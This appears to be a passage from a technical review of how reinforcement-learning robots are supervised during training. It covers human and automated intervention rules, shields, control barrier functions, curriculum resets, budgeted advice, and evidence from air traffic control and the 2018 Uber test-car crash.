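When the teacher is a person, there is often no written rule for when to step in. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, train real robots with human corrections, and the test in their published algorithm is just "if human intervenes". With their method, people intervened at a rate of 12% when the robot plugged in a phone charger, 17% when it hung up a snack packet and 65% when it aligned a piece of cloth. Without a stated rule, it is hard to know how much of this variation came from the robot's difficulties and how much from what people were willing to tolerate.

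In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the rule from people's behaviour. They recorded about 200,000 steps as eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, then trained a separate value function for each task to judge the robot's actions. By this measure, the actions were almost as good when people stepped in as when they didn't. The takeovers differed in that the robot's value had stopped rising or had fallen over the preceding steps.

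The participants were therefore using something close to a performance trigger, and they waited before acting on it. Teegavarapu and colleagues model this with one probability of intervening when progress over $k$ steps is below $\delta$ and another otherwise. When they used simulated teachers to rank six learning algorithms, this model produced the same ranking as real people. A model based on reactions to single bad actions matched the human ranking less well. The agreement is encouraging, but six algorithms is a small sample, and the researchers had tuned $k$ and $\delta$ to human data.

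Supervisors who wait for progress to stall are not necessarily ignoring danger. A simulated arm that fumbles a grasp loses only time, so its supervisors could safely wait, but a person who waited like that beside the open edge would step in too late. In the driving experiments of Peng and colleagues, many interventions came when an accident was near. Some supervisors may also have seemed patient because they reacted slowly, since a person who needs a second to react takes over after the bad action has passed.

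### Thresholds set by a budget

A written rule still needs a numerical threshold. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) derives it from how often the supervisor is willing to be called. The robot learns by imitating the supervisor's actions, without a reward, and asks for help when either of two scores is too high.

The first score is novelty. The researchers train several copies of the policy on different samples of the supervisor's demonstrations and measure how much their proposed actions vary. Wide disagreement suggests that the demonstrations did not cover the present state. The other score, which they call risk, is

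$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ estimates the discounted chance that the robot will complete its task. In the terms used here, this is a performance trigger, because it measures the chance of failing at the task and not the chance of doing harm. It catches a robot that is stuck in a familiar place, such as one that has wedged a ring against the side of the peg it should slide over.

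The supervisor chooses a budget, $\alpha_h$, for the share of steps on which the robot may call for help. With $\alpha_h = 0.01$, each threshold is set so that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. Novelty and risk have separate thresholds, so the total share of steps with calls can be nearly double the budget. In the ring task, novelty caused calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

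After training, the robot completed the ring task alone in 73 of 100 trials. It completed 57 when the human had chosen when to intervene during training. Both scores contributed, since removing either one reduced the result to 49. In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed an average of 9.2 insertions when they used this method to call for help, and 5.1 when the people had to watch all three and decide when to step in.

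A budget is a sensible way to share out help with poor performance, but a dangerous way to control catastrophic risk. If 3% of a robot's states are dangerous, a 1% threshold leaves most of them uncovered. If none are dangerous, the robot still asks for help in the most unusual 1%. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the budget at night, when fewer operators are available. That works for a stuck robot, which can wait until morning, but the edge of the table is just as dangerous at night. For catastrophic actions, the acceptable risk should determine the threshold, and the threshold should determine the number of supervisors.

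Cai and colleagues raise another objection to fixed thresholds on uncertainty, that uncertainty can be a poor guide to when a person would step in. In their driving simulator, a car in front turned suddenly and the supervisor saw the need to intervene, but the copies of the policy agreed with each other and the uncertainty stayed low. Later, a more skilled learner could handle a bend on its own, yet the uncertainty was high enough to trigger a request for help.

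Cai and colleagues instead learn the score from the supervisor's interventions. They train it towards −1 for the person's action and +1 for the learner's action whenever the two differ by more than a set amount. They also pass high scores back to earlier states, so the learner can ask for help before it makes a mistake. As the learner starts to act more like the person, its scores fall and it asks less often. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of human takeovers and learning efficiency.

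The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* finds that fixed rules are easy to inspect but break down when conditions change, while learned rules adapt but are hard to predict. This unpredictability matters more as the stakes rise, which is a reason to keep a human backup, as *UniIntervene++* does.

### Handing control back

If the teacher uses the same threshold for taking over and for returning control, control may switch back and forth constantly. Suppose a controller takes over 12.5 centimetres from the drop, backs the robot away and releases it at 13 centimetres. A robot that still prefers "right" will return to the threshold almost immediately.

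The usual solution is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it. A thermostat does the same when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. *LazyDAgger* (2021) applied the idea to a robot that handed control to its supervisor when it predicted that its action would differ too much from the supervisor's. The method switched control far less often than the methods it was compared with.

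ThriftyDAgger also uses a stricter test for returning control to the robot. With a 1% budget, the robot asks for help when its risk is higher than in 99% of the states it has visited, but it takes back control only when its risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to the supervisor's. A close match suggests that the state is familiar and that the robot's risk estimate can be trusted.

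Longer interventions mean more work for the supervisor each time. Hoque and colleagues define the total burden as

$$B = C \times (L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of interventions, $L$ is the time lost in switching and $I$ is the number of actions the supervisor takes per intervention. In successful training episodes on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per episode. SafeDAgger, an earlier method with a single threshold, needed 3.89 interventions but only 19.8 human actions. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch costs more than about eight time steps. That is likely for a person who has to stop other work and understand what the robot is doing, but not for an automated controller that can switch instantly.

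Agreement between the learner and the teacher can be a poor signal for handing back control. Hoque and colleagues note that a large difference between two actions may not matter when a gripper is moving through empty space, while a small one can ruin a grasp. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that trained robots and their supervisors often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from opposite sides. If the person steers left around the books and the robot would go right, they may never agree, although either route would work. When poor performance prompted the intervention, renewed progress is probably a better reason to hand back control.

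After a risk trigger, the teacher also has to leave enough room to intervene again. A person who needs 70 centimetres to stop the faster robot should not release it 50 centimetres from the drop, even if it is stationary and its proposed action is a left turn, because its next random move could send it towards the edge too fast for the person to stop it in time.

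## Automated controllers as supervisors

A controller that reacts in a twentieth of a second can let the robot explore far more of the table than a person can. But a person may recognise a danger that nobody has mentioned, while a controller can act only on what its designer has built into it. To supervise a learner, it needs:

- a description of the states to avoid, such as any position past the edge
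- a way to predict which actions lead there, because a rolling robot can be past saving while it is still on the table
- a safe replacement that works from wherever the controller takes over, since braking is no use to a robot that is already too close to stop

Designers can write an automated supervisor by hand, derive it from a model, or train it on data. How far people can trust it depends largely on the method.

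### A threshold for harm and a backup policy

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a learner to explore the controls of an industrial plant without damaging it. They describe harm through the reward. A transition, meaning one step from a state to the next, is fatal if its reward is below a threshold $\tau$. They then sort the states:

- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee to avoid a fatal transition from there. It is past the point of no return.
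- A state is critical if a guaranteed escape still exists, but at least one action is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state.
- Every other state is safe.

The robot rolling towards the drop at 30 centimetres per second needs 4.5 centimetres to stop. At that speed, a position 3 centimetres from the edge is supercritical, one 6 centimetres away is critical, and the middle of the table is safe.

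The threshold works only if every serious harm lowers the reward. If a fall gives a reward of −100, setting $\tau$ to −50 marks falls as fatal, but it does not mark a collision with someone's hand if the reward ignores collisions.

Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. At each step, the learner can raise the fuel level $f$ by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone. More fuel gives more power, but it can also make the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. The humming $h$ and the reward $r$ follow

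$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \tfrac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right), \qquad r_t = 4f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2$$

and a reward below −1 is fatal. Suppose the fuel level has reached 0.95 and the humming is 1. The reward is about 3.6, which looks excellent, but the turbine is already past saving. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming grows to about 10 within five steps and the reward falls to about −2.2. No other sequence of actions avoids a fatal transition either.

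A supervisor that checked only the present reward would miss this. Hans and colleagues therefore use a safety function, which estimates the lowest single reward that would follow if the learner took an action and then handed control to a backup policy. The system fits this function to data from its own exploration. When the learner reaches an unfamiliar state and cannot choose a safe action, the backup policy takes over and leads it back to familiar states.

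Many plants already have a cautious controller that can serve as the backup. In the simulation, it raised the fuel level whenever it was at or below 0.4 and lowered it otherwise, which lets the humming fade. Where no such controller exists, Hans and colleagues propose learning one with a changed value equation:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[\, r,\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a') \right]$$

Ordinary Q-learning values an action by the sum of future rewards, while this equation uses the lowest of them. Suppose one route brings rewards of 5, 5, −2 and 5, and another brings 1 four times. Without discounting, the sums are 13 and 4, so an ordinary learner takes the first route. A learner using this equation compares the lowest rewards, −2 and 1, and takes the second route.

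The learner also explores outwards from its starting point, trying every action that seems safe in the nearest states before it explores from the states those actions led to.

Hans and colleagues ran the method once with the ready-made backup and once with a backup learned from 324 recorded transitions. Neither run caused a fatal transition, and both collected enough data for one learning algorithm to match the best possible average reward of 1.166. But the learned backup was less safe, so the safety function rejected actions unnecessarily early and the learner explored a smaller area.

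The two runs are encouraging, but they are not a guarantee. The method requires a safe starting state and a backup that actually leads back to safety. It also depends on estimates, and Hans and colleagues left dealing with errors in those estimates to future work.

### Shields that limit or correct the learner's choices

A supervisor can offer a firmer guarantee if its designer knows the limits of what the environment can do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from rules written in temporal logic and an abstraction of the environment. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements such as "this must never happen" or "after this, that must hold for two more steps". The abstraction is a simplified model of everything the environment might do.

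One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and always flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The learner's task is to save energy, but the shield needs no information about the heater's energy use.

The shield comes from solving a two-player game. One player, the environment, determines what happens next, within the limits of the abstraction, and the other chooses the valve setting. An algorithm finds all the states from which the second player can always avoid breaking a rule, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the system within those states.

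In the tank, this prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. If it opened at 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. If the valve closed at 3 litres, the tank might be empty three seconds later, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the learner's choice. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. In the last position before the drop, the robot on the table would receive "forward", "back" and "left". A post-posed shield lets the learner propose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. If the robot proposed "right", the shield would send "left" to the motors. If the learner ranks several actions, the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Because a post-posed shield doesn't require the learner to take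 a list of actions as input, it also works with a policy that has finished training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both forms always leave the learner at least one action and never let it break a rule. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could make that action lead to a violation.

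The proof depends on the abstraction covering what the real environment does. If a faulty pipe delivered 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The proof doesn't cover this case, because any behaviour outside the abstraction counts as a win for the shield in the game.

### Slowing down near a boundary

This kind of shield reasons about a finite list of states. For machines that move continuously, engineers often use control barrier functions, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) survey in *Control Barrier Functions*. They assume that the state changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ is the command. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere. For the robot, this could be its distance from the edge. The function is a control barrier function if,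 in every state, the available commands $U$ satisfy

$$\sup_{u \in U}\ \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\nabla h$ is the gradient of $h$, and the product on the left is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$. The designer chooses $\alpha$, an increasing function that equals 0 at 0. Under this condition, there must always be a command that keeps the safety margin from shrinking faster than $\alpha$ allows, and at the boundary the margin may not shrink at all.

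Suppose the robot's motors can set its speed instantly and the designer chooses $\alpha(h) = 2h$. When the robot is $d$ centimetres from the edge, it may then approach at up to $2d$ centimetres per second, so its limit is 40 centimetres per second at 20 centimetres, 10 at 5 centimetres and zero at the edge. Some earlier definitions effectively required that the margin never shrink, which would have stopped the robot from moving any closer to the edge, even from the middle of the table.

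To supervise a learner, the controller finds the permitted command closest to the proposed one, $k(x)$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - k(x) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

If the learner proposes 30 centimetres per second at a distance of 20 centimetres, the controller leaves the speed unchanged. At 5 centimetres, it reduces the speed to 10 centimetres per second. The robot can therefore explore for longer than it could under a supervisor that took over completely at a fixed distance.

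Ames and colleagues state the guarantee for a control barrier function $h$ whose gradient is not zero on the boundary of the safe set. If the system starts in the safe set, any controller that obeys the inequality and doesn't change its commands too abruptly keeps it there forever. If noise pushes the system out, the same controller drives it back, but this is little help if, for example, a robot has already fallen.

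The guarantee assumes an accurate model and commands strong enough to satisfy the inequality. Distance alone is not a valid barrier function for a robot with limited brakes. Suppose a faster robot, whose brakes slow it by one metre per second every second, is 60 centimetres from the edge and approaching at 120 centimetres per second. It obeys the rule that its speed may not exceed $2d$, but it needs 72 centimetres to stop, so it will drive off the table.

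Ames and colleagues return to the backup policy to solve this problem. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines $h$ as the smallest distance from the edge that the robot would reach if the manoeuvre began now. For the fast robot, $h$ is 60 − 72, or −12 centimetres, so the state is already outside the safe set and the controller would have slowed the robot earlier. Under certain smoothness conditions, the manoeuvre satisfies the inequality everywhere in the new safe set, so the robot always has a safe action available there.

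Without such a construction, there may be no command that satisfies both the safety rule and the limits of the motors. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests to check for this in advance, mainly for systems with linear dynamics. Disturbances also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set, so a sensible designer puts the boundary some distance before the drop.

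### A teacher that chooses between rescues

In each of these methods, one form of protection stays in place throughout training. But the protection that suits a beginner may hold back a learner that has improved. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) built an automated teacher with a library of reset controllers, each of which moves the learner to safety in a different way. The teacher learns which controllers to use at each stage of training, although it cannot perform the learner's task and has no model of the environment.

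Each reset controller has a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put a learner that enters one. Turchetta and colleagues prove that a learner causes no failures during training if the trigger states include every unsafe state and no single action can lead from outside the trigger states to an unsafe state. People still have to design the controllers, which may take some local knowledge of how the environment behaves.

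The teacher intervenes only during training, so it also limits how often the learner may need rescuing. If the learner meets a limit of 0.1 rescues per episode, it will fail in at most one episode in ten when it acts alone, because at worst every rescue prevented a failure.

The teacher starts with one controller and switches to the next when the learner's return is high enough and its violation rate is low enough. To find a good sequence of controllers and good thresholds for switching, the teacher trains one new learner after another and adjusts its choices based on each learner's final performance.

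Turchetta and colleagues first tested this on Frozen Lake, a 10 × 10 grid in which the learner has to reach a goal without entering dangerous squares. The ice is slippery, so the learner moves in its chosen direction only 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other otherwise. Two soft resets, triggered one or two squares from danger, returned the learner to its previous position. A hard reset, triggered one square from danger, sent it back to the start. The teacher refined its choices on 30 learners, and Turchetta and colleagues then evaluated each method on ten new ones. They repeated the procedure three times, with these average results:

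| Supervision during training | Success when acting alone | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| Soft reset, one square away | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset, two squares away | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| Earlier method that learns afresh with each learner | 57.4% | 0 |
| Learned sequence of resets | 96.0% | 0 |

The hard reset sent learners back so often that they never found the goal. The soft resets let them find it, but also let them recover from mistakes in a way the real task doesn't allow, so their progress levelled off. The teacher learned to begin with a soft reset and switch to the hard one later.

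The second test was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground. The ground changes in every episode, and the learner cannot observe the craft's height above it. Two reset controllers kept the craft inside a funnel above the pad, one using a narrow funnel and the other a wide one. Both also intervened over the pad if the craft tilted too far or its vertical speed was unsafe.

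| Supervision during training | Success when acting alone | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 1,251 |
| Narrow funnel | 72.7% | 0.9 |
| Wide funnel | 79.2% | 3.5 |
| Narrow, then wide | 89.2% | 1.7 |

The narrow funnel made learning easy at first but kept the learner from seeing much of the environment. Starting with a narrow funnel and then widening it gave about the same final success as no supervision, with roughly 700 times fewer failures in training. The same sequence also worked on learners it had not been designed for. Learners with noisy sensors succeeded 83.4% of the time, against 86.0% without supervision, and failed 2.6 times during training instead of 1,696. Learners with a smaller neural network succeeded 92.1% of the time, against 94.5% without supervision, and failed 1.9 times instead of 1,175.

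These results are strong evidence that a teacher can protect a learner without being able to do its task, but weaker evidence about what happens after the teacher leaves. In one set of Lunar Lander evaluations, learners trained with the teacher's sequence failed in 10.5% of landings, compared with 7.9% for learners that had trained alone. The resets also gave the learner a lot of help, since they moved a falling spacecraft to a safer position and stopped its motion completely. A simulator can do that, but a real craft would need something like a tether.

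### Supervisors built from data

Real robot arms often need help during training because they are stuck, not because they are about to break something. For example, an arm may keep pushing a plug against the side of a socket until a person guides it to the hole. In HIL-SERL, a widely used method, a human operator gives this kind of help throughout training. Three systems from 2026 are designed to automate the operator's work.

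The simplest automated supervisor is AutoSERL, by Liu et al., which learns very little itself. It applies hand-written geometric rules to a recording of one successful attempt. At each step, it compares the position of the robot's hand with a section of the recorded path that moves forward over time. If the hand is more than 2 centimetres away and the nearest point on that section is not behind it, AutoSERL guides the hand towards that point until it is within 5 millimetres. If the hand has made almost no progress for 20 steps near the target, AutoSERL moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the recording. Once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten interventions, AutoSERL switches off permanently.

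On six tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and opening a drawer, every robot trained this way succeeded in 50 of 50 attempts after 8 to 45 minutes of training. Robots trained with 20 recorded demonstrations but no interventions succeeded in at most 20 of 50 attempts after the same training time. AutoSERL was at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks. However, the starting positions did not vary in these comparisons, which suits a method that follows one recording.

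AutoSERL also shows that automated interventions can hurt performance. When Liu and colleagues kept the guidance but removed the recovery from stuck positions, the robots did worse than with no interventions, because the guidance sometimes led them into places where they were nearly stuck. When the researchers never switched the interventions off in the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined, partly because the robot came to rely on the corrections.

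Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train the supervisor on data from successful and failed attempts. It predicts the result of the robot's next action and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, as a value $V$ between 0 and 1. It then measures how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate $\epsilon$:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^{\,i}\left[\epsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\right]$$

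Here $K$ is the number of recent steps included in the score, and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. If $K = 3$, $\gamma_r = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, and the robot has made no progress for three steps, the score is $0.7 \times 0.035$, or about 0.025, at $V = 0.3$, but only 0.0035 at $V = 0.9$. The supervisor is therefore slower to intervene near the end of the task, where small adjustments are normal.

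When the score is high enough, the system searches its memory for a similar failure from which the robot later recovered. A separate policy then steers the robot towards the state it reached that time. Across five tasks, the average success rate was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, though each task was attempted only 20 times. A person intervened on 14.6% of steps, down from 34.3%.

*UniIntervene++* keeps learning while the robot learns. Its scheduler chooses among three controllers: the robot's own policy, a correction towards a recorded path, and a program that assembles movements and gripper actions from the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler learns the value of each controller from the results and receives a small penalty for using either form of help. At intervals it also makes the robot act alone, because otherwise it might keep using the program and never detect that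 the robot no longer needed it.

On one task, moving a ring, the robot's own share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0 to 88%. The averages over five tasks were:

| Supervisor | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator (HIL-SERL) | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

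The winning system's developers made the comparison themselves. Two of UniIntervene's figures for human control, 15.8% for inserting a tube and 10.9% for wiping a whiteboard, also match those in the earlier study exactly, so they may not be new measurements.

The fall in human control is still large, but the total amount of help did not fall. UniIntervene++ or a person was in control for 56% of all training steps, slightly more than the human operator's share under HIL-SERL. Much of the improvement also came from the program, since success on both tasks tested without it fell to zero. Someone has to write such a program for each task, and the table doesn't include that work.

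Ring transfer took about 131 minutes of robot time, and a person controlled the robot for about 24 seconds of it. The person still had to stand by, because the system left emergencies to them. Most takeovers were of this kind and came early in training, when the robot might enter an unsafe state. UniIntervene's trigger also responds to stalled progress, not danger. These systems have therefore automated most of the routine help, but they do not protect against catastrophic actions as a shield or barrier function does. A robot could use one of these safeguards alongside an automated supervisor.

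### Omissions and excessive caution

An automated controller can check the robot at every step, and it applies the same test in the tenth hour of training as in the first minute. It also consistently misses failures that its tests don't cover. In the ring task, AutoSERL's robot closed its gripper without grasping anything. The rules tracked the hand's position but didn't check whether it was holding anything, so they guided the robot back to the recorded path and it moved to the destination with an empty gripper.

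That mistake used up one attempt, but a missing rule can also make the replacement action itself harmful. Suppose a technician is repairing the water tank's inlet pipe while the level is low. The shield has rules about the level and the valve, but none about people, so it opens the valve. A classifier trained on a person's decisions, like the one in the Atari experiment, can learn to recognize dangers that nobody wrote down, but only if they occurred while the person was watching.

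Adding more forbidden states makes omissions less likely but can leave the learner too little room to explore. Uncertainty in the model also makes a shield more cautious. If the tank always loses a litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would bring it to at most 97, but the shield forbids this because its abstraction includes the possibility of no outflow. A barrier function can bring a system to a standstill. If the robot's goal is directly behind the pile of books, the smallest safe change to "drive straight ahead" may be to stop in front of the pile and stay there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and unbounded paths.

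Excessive caution in a controller is easier to find than a danger missing from its description, because the caution leaves evidence in the training log. The same action is blocked hundreds of times, or the robot sits in front of the books with its value unchanged. An engineer can then refine the model or move the boundary. When the description omits a danger, the controller allows the action, and nothing unusual appears in the log until the harm occurs. It therefore makes sense to start with a controller that is too strict and relax it gradually, while a person watches for the dangers it can't detect.

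## Human supervisors: attention, speed and cost

A person who watches for dangers that a controller can't detect is busy at the start of training but has almost nothing to do later. In the Atari experiment, the person watching Pong saw a catastrophic attempt about every two minutes at first, but once the learner had learned to avoid them, there would have been only one every 22 hours. A supervisor at that stage could still intervene, but would spend nearly all the time watching a screen where nothing was wrong. The person's miss rate may also rise as dangerous actions become rare, which is when each miss is hardest to notice.

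### What monitoring does to air traffic controllers

Much of the evidence comes from air traffic control. Under the Free Flight proposals, pilots would have chosen their own routes and kept their own distance from other aircraft, while controllers mostly monitored them. Researchers wanted to know whether a monitoring controller would still notice a conflict, meaning two aircraft on course to pass too close.

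Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, compared active control with passive monitoring in a simulation with 18 controllers, under moderate and high traffic. They measured how accurately and how early the controllers detected conflicts, their mental workload, and their memory of where the aircraft were. Passive monitoring and high traffic each made conflict detection worse. They recommended that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft.

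According to an unverified online summary of the experiment, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, the monitoring controllers noticed conflicts later but did not miss a significantly larger share of them. The average warning was 251 seconds under active control and 197 seconds under monitoring. These figures need checking against the original, because the summary also counts 14 controllers instead of 18. If they are right, monitoring delayed detection by nearly a minute. A controller with three minutes left can still act, but a delay that long would leave a teacher no time to stop a robot that is a second from the edge.

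Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, directly studied controllers' awareness of traffic for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Sixteen controllers from 12 centres each worked four 30-minute runs in a simulated sector. They controlled the traffic in two runs and only monitored it in the other two. In each pair, an aircraft entered the sector about every two minutes in one run and every minute in the other. Six times per run, an experimenter telephoned with a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and timed the answer. Slower answers indicated poorer awareness.

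The controllers were slower when they monitored. Heavier traffic sharply reduced their awareness while they monitored but had no effect on it while they were in control. They also remembered fewer aircraft positions after monitoring. Yet in questionnaires after each run, they rated their awareness while monitoring as no worse than when they were in control, and they found monitoring less work, so a supervisor in this position has no reason to ask for help or a break.

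Hilburn and Pekela (1999, *Free Flight and the Air Traffic Controller*) also reported difficulties in monitoring self-separating traffic in a series of four studies, though they thought better displays might help.

None of these experiments involved a learner, which may be easier or harder to supervise than aircraft. The aircraft in Willems and Truitt's monitoring runs avoided each other without help, so the study shows a loss of awareness but not a missed disaster. An exploring learner makes visible mistakes, which may keep its teacher more alert, but those mistakes can also hide the start of a dangerous one, and many learners act much faster than aircraft converge. The controllers were also experts, fully qualified for more than nine years on average in Willems and Truitt's study, whereas a teacher may have far less experience of the learner's task. The finding most likely to carry over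 is that people can lose track of a situation without feeling that they have, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to aircraft.

### When a program does the watching

A program could monitor for danger and alert the person only when it detects some. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with eight retired air traffic controllers. In one condition, the radar screen hid all the aircraft until a program detected a potential conflict. The screen then showed the whole sector with the two aircraft highlighted, and the controller had to resolve the conflict. In the other condition, the controllers watched the traffic and found conflicts themselves.

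In hour-long runs, the controllers rated their workload lower with the program than without it. On a six-point scale, their average rating was 1.7 instead of 2.5 in normal traffic, and 2.1 instead of 3.1 with 20% more traffic. They answered slightly fewer questions about the traffic correctly (70% to 75% instead of 74% to 78%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Their correct answers took about a second longer. They resolved conflicts in an average of 45 seconds with the program and 68 seconds without it, but this difference was not significant either.

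These results are more encouraging than those on monitoring, although eight people are too few to rule out a modest loss of awareness. The program gave the controllers a task whenever it showed them anything, but a controller with a blank screen cannot catch a conflict the program has missed.

The screen also went blank again as soon as a conflict was resolved. If a controller had turned an aircraft off its course, they had to switch the display on by hand to see when to turn it back, which some participants found cumbersome. A teacher who rescues a robot also needs to keep watching until it is safe to return control.

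### A test driver and a car without its warning system

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Although the case was not about reinforcement learning, the operator in the driver's seat had an active teacher's job of watching the system and taking over before it did harm.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second loop of an established test route. It approached at 45 miles per hour as the pedestrian pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian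 or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its designers allowed its brakes to handle, and they had left such emergencies to the operator.

The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked back at the road about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 20 metres in a second. If hard braking slows it by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 29 metres to stop, even if the driver reacts instantly, so the operator looked up too late to stop the car. In 5.6 seconds, however, the car would have covered about 113 metres. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to notice the pedestrian and reach for the brake would have used 30 of those metres and could have stopped with more than 50 to spare. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would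 probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that usually works. The contributing factors included Uber's weak oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against complacency. Uber had also switched off Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, without fully replacing them. Volvo's system for detecting whether the driver was alert was off too. After the crash, Uber made the collision warning and emergency braking available during automated driving.

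This was a failure of attention, since the operator could take control at any time. An alert could have brought her eyes back to the road, but it would have been hard to design. The system had not recognised a pedestrian, so an early alert would have had to sound for any unclassified object that might enter the car's path. Many of those objects would be harmless, and operators might learn to ignore the alert.

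The crash shows that a person with full authority and a simple instruction to pay attention can be a weak last defence. A different operator might have been watching, and a single crash cannot show how often human supervisors fail. A person teaching a reinforcement learner is in a similar position after a long run of successful episodes.

### Advice under a fixed budget

A teacher with limited attention can save it for the moments when it helps the learner most. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) describe this problem as advising under a budget, where the teacher can give at most $B$ pieces of advice in total. At each step, the teacher either uses one to tell the learner what to do or stays silent.

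A common rule, called Importance Advising, spends advice where the choice of action matters most. Using the teacher's own value estimates, it gives advice when

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a) > t$$

where $t$ is a threshold. In the middle of the table, the best and worst moves differ by a point or so. Beside the drop, "forward" is worth at least 5.9 and "right" is worth −100, a gap of more than 105. With a threshold of 50, the teacher would give advice only along the edge.

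That still wastes a lot of advice. If the robot already prefers the best route, a teacher with a budget of 100 pieces of advice gives six on every crossing and runs out during the 17th. A variant called Mistake Correcting gives advice only if the learner's proposed action is also wrong. A robot with ε = 0.1 proposes a wrong move on 7.5% of its steps, or an average of 0.45 times per six-move crossing, so the same budget lasts for about 220 crossings.

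The second rule requires the teacher to know the learner's proposed action in advance. A robot can report it, but Fachantidis and colleagues point out that nobody could expect a human playing a fast game to announce each move. They therefore propose a teacher that learns when to advise and can work without knowing the proposed action.

They also warn that advice that would be right for the teacher can be wrong for the learner, because the teacher's values assume that the learner will go on to act as the teacher would. A teacher that never slips would correctly value the open edge at 5.9 and the railed route at 4.3, so it would send the robot along the edge. But a robot that makes random moves and then loses its teacher has about a 14% chance of falling on each crossing. Since a fall scores −100, the edge route's value for that robot is roughly −6.

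A budget of this kind is therefore reasonable when advice is meant to speed up learning, because running out only slows progress. But if the teacher is also the only protection against a fall, the learner is unprotected as soon as the budget runs out.

### Letting the learner call for attention

Even when advice is limited, the teacher still has to look at every state to decide whether to give any. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, measured this attention separately from the advice. They used the game Pac-Man, in which the player collects pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase. The teacher was a trained program, so the experiment measured how much attention each method would require but did not test whether a person could supply it.

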